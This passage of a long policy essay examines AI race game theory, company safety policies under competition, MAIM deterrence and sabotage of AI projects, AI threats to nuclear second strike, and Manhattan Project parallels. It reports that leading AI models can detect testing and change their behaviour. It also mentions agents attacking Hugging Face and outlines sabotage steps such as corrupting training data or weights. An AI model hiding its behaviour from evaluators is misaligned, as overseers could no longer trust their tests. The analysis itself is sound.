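
So both countries should much prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following payoffs, in which the first number is for the United States and the second for China. (Their printed table has the unequal pairs the other way round, which fits their explanation only if China's number comes first.)

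| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to race only if it expects the other to. The outcome is stable if both hold back or if both race, so which one they reach depends on whether they can reassure each other.

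With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for the United States as long as it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that China will do the same. That is why Katzke and Futerman (2025) say in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* that checks on an agreement needn't be perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were 3, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were 1.5, racing would be the better choice even if China were certain to hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

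*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a government might build superintelligence despite a real danger of extinction. Suppose the United States is about to build it and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence, because 10% is the smaller risk.

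A small change would reverse this decision. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10% would be enough, and a less extreme view of China would almost be enough. If American officials thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as extinction, and that China also had a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would be about as bad as an 11% risk of extinction, which is only slightly worse than building.

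A weakness of the argument is that it treats each country as one person. A president or company head who expected to control the superintelligence might not see concentrated power as a harm. Leaders might also accept that superintelligence would be decisive but think their own engineers could easily control it. To them, racing would look much better than it does in the table.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, reaches a more conditional result. In its model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. That country gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance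 x, below 50%, of finishing first.

Suppose the rival develops at normal speed. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also brings about the cost c. So accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The advantage of accelerating is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, the country accelerates and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, it stays at normal speed as long as its rival does, and the game is much like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title of the RAND study therefore describes only one of its two cases.

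If the rival has already accelerated, both countries bear c in any case, so a country always gains by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that one hasty project creates all the extra danger. If a second hasty project added more than 16 to that danger, staying slow would be better even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues say future work could change this assumption, as well as their assumption that both countries see the risks in the same way.

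They also studied a longer game, in which the countries choose again in each round until somebody builds AGI. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because both sides then have more to gain from ordinary progress. With c at 10, accelerating offers a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives in the current round. When the chance of that is 10%, countries will stay at normal speed if it earns them at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating would. When the chance is 50%, it has to earn them at least 6 more. An agreement should therefore be easier to reach early. Unfortunately, accelerating probably earns AI companies more money in the meantime. A newer RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

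A philosophy teacher's LessWrong post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the same question in terms of the chance of losing control, q. If nobody builds superintelligence, the payoff is zero. Building it alone gives a prize W with probability 1 − q and a catastrophe with probability q. If the catastrophe is r times as bad as the prize is good, a country whose rival has stopped will want to stop too when

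q > 1/(1 + r)

If the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, q has to be above 50%. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad, q has to be above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, q has to be above 1%. If q is 5%, one of the medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the catastrophe would have to be at least 19 times as bad.

The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He says nobody could retaliate against a rival who had secretly succeeded. The reply is partly convincing, since a country that would probably destroy itself by succeeding has little reason to try in secret. But it doesn't help against a rival who thinks q is tiny. One reader also objects that the people making the decision might gain enormously, for instance if superintelligence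 could cure ageing.

These analyses disagree less than their titles suggest. In all of them, a country should stop if its rival has stopped and winning alone looks worse than both sides holding back, though they differ over how dangerous winning would be. They also agree that a country should race if its rival is certain to, but this conclusion depends on assuming that only the first superintelligence matters. In the comments, the post's author concedes that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, then above some level of risk a country should stop whatever its rival does.

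### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that racing could be good for safety. In 2024 he wrote that the United States should get well ahead of its rivals so that it could "cash in" part of its lead when necessary and use the time to make AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, because the leader's safety level in the public setting is Δ/e, so a team that is far ahead can be more careful.

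In the model, however, the team gets its lead by luck, without having to take risks. A real company or country would have to race for its lead, then slow down just when the prize seemed closest. The lead would also have to last, and the best Chinese models are only months behind.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt the argument for political reasons. It relies on China not attacking first and on an American government wanting to use its lead for safety. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent also applies to an American monopoly, which could give power to a dictator in the United States.

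They see three risks in a race: a country could lose it, the competition could lead to war, and everyone could lose control of the AI. AI makes war more likely in some new ways. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries could go to war, each believing it would probably win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time, less money and fewer researchers for work on preventing misalignment. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and discourages the United States and China from working together on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

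All the models in this section place the danger at the moment somebody builds AGI or superintelligence, but some of it may come earlier. The essays collected by Perry World House and RAND differ on whether the greater risk is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how close anyone is to building it.

### What companies do under pressure

Some AI companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

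Such a clause has a sensible basis, since stricter safeguards on OpenAI's model will prevent fewer attacks if a rival's model already gives anyone help with a biological weapon. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, just as the most optimistic actor decides for everyone in the unilateralist's curse. Requiring each company to stay safer than its rival would slow this decline but not stop it.

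Anthropic's policy has changed in a similar direction. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with the dangers of its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were advancing rapidly. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In the terms of *The Manhattan Trap*, the company would rather hold back if the others did, but doesn't trust them to.

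In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The closure alone doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models less, because other teams may have taken over the work. But it fits a pattern, since OpenAI broke up another safety team in 2024, when Jan Leike, one of that team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

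Competition also appears to have shortened safety testing. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before it released the model in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to examine new models and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and a small update to an existing model may need less testing than a new one.

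Companies do not always release products as fast as they can. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and released it several weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up many potential sales by restricting Claude Mythos Preview. But a delay of a few weeks is a small sacrifice, and a company that is ahead can be more cautious than one that is behind, as the model with public information predicts.

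One company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Google declared a "code red", and The New York Times reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

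None of this proves how much of the carelessness comes from competition. A company with no rivals can also be careless, and OpenAI's weak isolation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been an ordinary engineering failure. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need a similar company without rivals, and none exists. The policies are better evidence than the incidents, because the companies cite their rivals in them as a reason for lowering their standards.

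Governments feel the pressure too. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. Rivalry between countries can therefore block regulation, the usual way to stop companies from undercutting one another on safety.

### How competition could make AI safer

The race models assume that safety work always slows development, but some of it makes the product better. Training AI on human feedback began partly as research into making models do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. A company that skipped this safety research would have fallen behind.

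Training models with human feedback also illustrates the effect that Stafford and colleagues describe. It made each model better behaved, but it made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people, which brought far more money into the race. It is therefore hard to say whether the research reduced the total danger.

Rivals can also push each other to be more careful. After Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its own that December and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the faults they found. A company might not have looked as hard for those faults in its own product. Researchers who are unhappy with one company's standards can also move to another, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

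But the same process can spread weaker policies. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had both made allowances for less careful rivals in their policies, other companies had less reason to promise anything stricter. Customers also reward only the kinds of safety they can see.

Car makers once had a similar problem, because few buyers could judge how well a car would protect them in a crash. Independent crash tests gave every car a public rating, and manufacturers began to compete for good ratings. Outside evaluators could do something similar for AI, but their job would be harder because, as Rendall and colleagues report, leading AI models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

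## Deterrence, sabotage and preventive attack between states

A country that fears losing the AI race can try to go faster, negotiate, or attack its rival's project. Governments had the same options over nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and some people urged them to attack. Deterrence, which means discouraging an enemy from acting by making the likely consequences too severe, eventually removed much of the temptation. Some strategists want to build similar deterrence around AI, while others worry that AI will destroy nuclear deterrence.

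### How nuclear deterrence became stable

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two states could destroy the other even if the other attacked first. This depends on second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the number of weapons that would survive matters more than the total. A country with a thousand bombers on a few airfields could lose them all in one attack. In a crisis, its enemy would have a reason to strike immediately, and the country would have a reason to use its bombers before they were destroyed.

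The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on it "must be to avert them", as Modern War Institute recalls. The weapons that made deterrence reasonably safe came much later. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on bombers, and the first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol only in November 1960. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union still had very few intercontinental missiles, White House staff sketched a surprise attack to disarm it. President Kennedy didn't pursue the idea. The next year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage, and set off the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

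By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both had plenty of missiles in submarines and hardened silos. In 1972, more than 25 years after the first bomb, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited defences against missiles. They agreed to stay vulnerable because a country with good enough defences could have attacked without fear of retaliation.

### Proposals to strike first

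In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell usually put this as an ultimatum, saying the West should threaten war, and mean it, unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

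The United States never launched a preventive attack while it alone had nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast. American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a surprise attack, and they didn't want another war or to look like the aggressor. They also had too few bombs, only about a dozen in mid-1947. In the early 1960s US officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

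Some governments have attacked nuclear programmes since then. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Attacking AI projects in the United States or China would be far riskier, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have.

### How MAIM would work

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) rests on the claim that a government would fear a rival's superintelligence however the project turned out. Everyone would be in danger if the rival lost control of it, and the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable such a project before it finishes. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build better AIs. They imagine one AI that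 works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, copied 10,000 times.

An attack would escalate in steps:

1. *Espionage.* Spies read a company's internal messages, get into its employees' phones and learn that it is preparing a recursion.
2. *Warning.* Their government states what it will not accept, and demands inspections or a halt.
3. *Covert sabotage.* Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the company may blame bad luck.
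4. *Open cyberattack.* Hackers delete code or shut down a data centre's cooling or power.
5. *Physical attack.* Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or the power stations that supply them.
6. *Wider hostilities.* The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this threat already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

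The threat of attack can keep the peace only if the rival can detect the project in time, both sides know roughly what will provoke an attack, and an attack would stop the project without growing into a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to help meet each of these conditions. States would publish their escalation ladders and agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They would build data centres far from cities and develop better cyberweapons so that they needn't use missiles. Inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site is following the rules, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services for customers.

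### Seeing the project in time

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the explosion on a paper filter. According to Modern War Institute, some senior officials didn't want to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb and needed more evidence. But the dust could have come only from a nuclear reaction, and President Truman announced the test within a month.

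Modern War Institute expects no equivalent of those filters when someone first builds superintelligence, and even the makers may take a while to agree on what they have. The filters could also detect a bomb only after it exploded, whereas MAIM requires a state to detect a rival's project before it succeeds. American intelligence failed to do that in 1949, when the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

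AI is easier to watch in one respect, because satellites can spot large data centres. But they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. The size of a site is also a poor guide if final training needs as little computing power as Kaplan's account suggests. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress more reliably than they can.

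A government could learn more from spies than from satellites, and security at most AI companies is weak. But even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with permission, could estimate only very roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign agent reading stolen messages would struggle to do better, and a government would have to use that evidence to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

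Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply to Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that rivals would be just as badly informed and just as frightened without MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work.

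### Knowing where the line is

AI improves a little at a time, so no single advance is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a country can get all the way to advanced AI through steps that are each too small to justify a war. They list seven features that make MAD work, such as clear red lines and attribution, and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

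Hendrycks and Khoja call such comparisons unhelpful, because MAD threatens retaliation and MAIM threatens pre-emption. They are right about attribution, since sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never finds out who did it, and a victim who doesn't know whom to blame can't easily retaliate. But pre-emption makes the problem of the red line worse, because a government must act on a forecast instead of waiting until it is certain that an attack has happened, as it could if it planned to retaliate.

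The proposed red line is the intelligence recursion, defined as fully autonomous AI research. But AI already shares this work with people, and nobody outside the project would see when the last important human contribution stopped.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a different worry about the same line. He thinks a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the key assumption is that there is some level of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would be safer, but it would also forbid more of the ordinary research that companies now do.

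Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because everybody would recognise a national blackout, whereas a vague red line for AI could leave states unsure whether it had been crossed.

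### Stopping the project

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote one of the earliest critiques of MAIM, which Mazarr summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Companies could rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere, and a copy of the weights would survive on a drive. There is a discouraging precedent in Iraq, which began a larger and more secret nuclear programme after the 1981 bombing.

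Hendrycks and Khoja rely more on the fragility of the chip supply, which a powerful state could block for months or years. This may be their strongest argument, but a blockade of Taiwan's chip factories would hurt nearly every country and could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

The RAND critique also questions whether the threat would deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a country whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let W be the value of succeeding, p the chance that a rival stops the attempt, and D the damage from the attack beyond the loss of the project itself. Trying is better than giving up if

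(1 − p)W > pD

If the harm from sabotage, D, is a tenth of the value of the prize, W, trying is worthwhile even when there is a 90% chance of sabotage. In nuclear deterrence, D is the destruction of the country, and if that is a hundred times as bad as the prize is good, a just over 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. MAIM's milder forms of sabotage do less damage, so they are less likely to start a war but also deter less.

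Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a rival carries on. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a slower, safer method. If it ignored every warning, its intentions would at least be clear. These benefits are real, but they would only delay the rival and provide information about it, not create a stalemate as reliable as that of the Cold War.

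### Keeping the fight small

Wildeford and Delaney think a government might be unwilling to carry out the threat. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance through AI, which may never happen, is better than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, so the bombing provides little evidence about whether a peacetime attack would stay limited.

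Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War was stable to the extent that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be ready to strike first. Each would study the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in the words of the RAND critique. Each would also have a reason to hurry, because the first to reach superintelligence might be able to block the other's attack.

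Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance deserves those words instead, and that other states could treat such a bid as an act of war. Whether that is reasonable depends on the project's purpose. A company training a model to sell to businesses may not see its work as a bid for dominance, but a foreign government sees a country whose president has said that whoever wins AI wins. Shared rules for distinguishing commercial projects from bids for dominance would help, but governments would need to agree on them before a crisis.

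Mazarr proposes promises not to attack, better intelligence, and a large effort to make society and its AI systems harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, and model their approach on the stabilising steps of the Cold War. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden its data centres so that nobody can gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues give the opposite advice in MAIM, which calls for everyone to leave data centres exposed to keep any state from racing ahead safely.

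Mazarr's approach makes more sense if superintelligence arrives through many small, uneven steps, as he expects, because no single step would be worth a war. If recursive self-improvement could produce it in months, well-hidden data centres would frighten rivals at the most dangerous time. Neither side can be sure how fast progress will be, and countries would have to decide where to build data centres years before they found out.

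### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could lead a state to attack a rival preventively. A preventive attack tries to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival threatens nobody yet. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that such an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

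Many people in AI are trying to spread these beliefs, some as a warning and others to win support for a race. Import AI points out that governments can't prepare for powerful AI unless they take it seriously, but taking it seriously might persuade them to attack.

In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Mueller stresses that fear of a disarming attack could drive a country to war even if such an attack were technically impossible. Mazarr sees little sign of that fear so far in Washington or Beijing. American officials think the United States is ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition. That could change quickly. At least one American analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough, even before it has AGI.

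### Could AI cancel the second strike?

If a country with superintelligence still couldn't escape nuclear retaliation, its rivals would have much less reason to fear it. The winner of the race would not "rule the world" (Goldstein and Salib 2025, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*). The losers could still protect their own territory, though the winner might beat their allies in smaller wars. The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends heavily on whether AI could prevent a nuclear second strike.

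Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do that in their interview with 80,000 Hours. A country could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the communications that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could shoot down the missiles that survived.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI might find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite searches for wakes. The other side could respond with jamming, or with underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of submarines. AI looks more useful against trucks that carry missiles, since it can search far more satellite images than people can. But the trucks' owners can build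 dummy trucks, cover roads with netting and move the real ones on cloudy nights.

The attacker needs almost perfect success, because one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all of them only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it will succeed about 90% of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fooled the AI once might fool it everywhere. Nobody could test the whole plan beforehand, so a president would have to trust a system that had never done the job.

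Missile defence would have to cope with hundreds of warheads and many more decoys within about half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Nuclear command communications may be more vulnerable, because AI is already good at finding software flaws. Even so, some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed.

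Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case that these obstacles could be overcome. He thinks the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI did most of the design and engineering, interceptors might cost $100,000, which would give the defender the advantage. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral taboo against one.

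Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold saving would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, though that might be enough for a much richer country. The two rocket companies whose accounts he uses spend roughly half to 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where some of the work is physical. His argument works better as a warning about a very large and lasting lead than as a forecast for the next few years.

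In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon argues that countermeasures would work. A threatened country could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Many of these methods are cheap and need no advanced AI. Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine the trust that holds a society together.

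Edward Geist, also of RAND, adds that AI may do more to help a country hide its forces than to help its enemy find them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", filling an enemy's sensors with convincing fakes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a weapon that could upset deterrence. Both could be right, since a country that can't find its enemy's submarines has less reason to attack, but one that can't trust its own warning systems may panic.

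American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars predicted the end of MAD in 2006 and repeated the warning 17 years later. Deterrence has outlasted such forecasts so far, mostly because the threatened side had time to adapt. Even so, deterrence had gaps. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

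For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. New satellites and interceptors take years to build and everyone can see them, but a country that used AI to better analyze data it already had might gain an advantage unnoticed. He thinks armed forces would still need time to test such a system and change their plans.

A threatened country could also protect its deterrent in ways that make the world more dangerous. It might build more warheads, allow junior officers to launch them, or set up an automatic launch system. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weak state threatening to blow up a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. All of these would make an accidental war more likely, whether or not AI could have disarmed the country.

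### Near-equals and a clear leader

Countries have less reason to attack one another when their AI projects are similarly advanced, because none of them expects to dominate. Sabotage also achieves less, because the attacker would have to stop several companies at once. If China disabled all of OpenAI's data centres, Anthropic and Google would carry on. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a rival's model weights as sabotage under MAIM, since theft narrows the gap between the thief and the rival.

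This works only while a small lead stays small. In an intelligence explosion, a small lead could grow fast, so even a country close behind the leader might have to decide quickly whether to attack.

| | Rivals have time to adapt | Progress outruns them |
|---|---|---|
| **Several near-equal projects** | Most stable; nobody expects to dominate, and sabotaging one project leaves the others | Each fears that a lead of a few months will become decisive, and may act on poor evidence |
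| **One clear leader** | Followers expand and protect their nuclear forces; an expensive arms race, but second strike probably survives | Most dangerous; followers may have only a short time to attack before the leader can disarm them |

In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the time states spend guessing about one another. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in effect that speed makes everyone careless. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but companies in a hurry tend to become more secretive.

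The table also leaves out countries that are not in the race. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but no AI project near the frontier. Close competition between the United States and China might reassure both, but Russia would still be far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting the projects that build them.

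## Whether one project would be safer than several

If rivalry between AI projects adds to the danger, a government could merge them. Americans who favour this often cite the Manhattan Project, but within that project General Groves funded several competing ways to make a bomb and kept the authority to combine them or shut them down.

### Many routes under one authority

In the spring of 1942, nobody knew which method would produce bomb material soonest. James Conant warned that dropping some of them early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In May, a committee recommended pursuing all the methods under consideration as fast as possible, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

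When Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need, they said they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

Groves built two kinds of plant at Oak Ridge to separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium. One used magnets, which bend the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. The other pumped a gas containing uranium through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules cross more easily. Plutonium was a backup for uranium. At Los Alamos, most of the early work went into a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another, while a small group studied implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides.

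In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor reached Los Alamos. Its nuclei split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would have started before the two pieces of plutonium came together, and the bomb would have fizzled. This left the project without a working design for plutonium. The gun design would still work with uranium, but the uranium plants were producing far too little.

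Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion in two weeks, and a year later the Trinity test succeeded. He also suggested using a third method, thermal diffusion, to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. In this method, uranium-235 collects near the heat source in a tall column of liquid. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of a small experimental plant. By April 1945 uranium was passing through all three plants in turn. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb, 1942-1944* concludes that it took all three to produce enough enriched uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war.

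A company that owned one of those plants would have had little reason to turn it into a supplier for a competitor, but Groves could order it. Nobody has that authority over today's AI companies. Their methods are also much more alike than magnets and porous barriers are, so having several companies gives less protection against a method failing than Groves's several routes did. RAND economists concluded in the 1950s that there is little to gain from trying more than three or four methods at once, even when they differ.

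Groves, though, used his authority to make the project faster rather than safer. Lenfle thinks that with more time its managers would probably have done more basic research before starting development. The project's leaders had also rejected thermal diffusion early on as less promising, and it was available in 1944 only because the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it independently for the US Navy. If the US government had put all atomic research under Groves in 1942, he might have had no thermal diffusion plant to copy.

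### Livermore, a rival with the same owner

In September 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over bomb work from the army, opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. One reason, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), was that some people, including Edward Teller, thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Other reasons it gives are that skilled competitors make one another more creative and that a second team reduces the risk of groupthink. Livermore's designers deliberately tried different ideas, and their first few bombs failed, which the Los Alamos National Laboratory admits made its own scientists gleeful.

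By 1955 Livermore's designs were succeeding. Livermore and Los Alamos later held more than 50 formal design competitions, and their rivalry produced warheads small enough for submarine missiles and explosives less likely to go off by accident. They also shared the results of disappointing tests. Los Alamos showed that one of Livermore's projects, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, wasn't feasible. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, describes an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

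Livermore's founding was less deliberate than this makes it sound. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) describes a commission that resisted Teller and the US Air Force until the physicist Ernest Lawrence offered a cheap solution that used an existing site and a group of young physicists who had done well in a recent bomb test. Livermore opened with 123 people, mainly to help Los Alamos, and had well over a thousand two years later.

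The US government owned both Los Alamos and Livermore, so it could benefit from their competition without worrying about which of them won. A merged AI project could likewise keep two teams and have each look for faults in the other's models. But the laboratories competed mostly to make better weapons, and two AI teams might compete to make AI more capable rather than safer. The bomb designers could also settle disagreements with nuclear tests, of which the United States carried out 1,032 between 1945 and 1992, whereas no experiment can yet show which of two AI models has the safer goals.

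### The case for a single project

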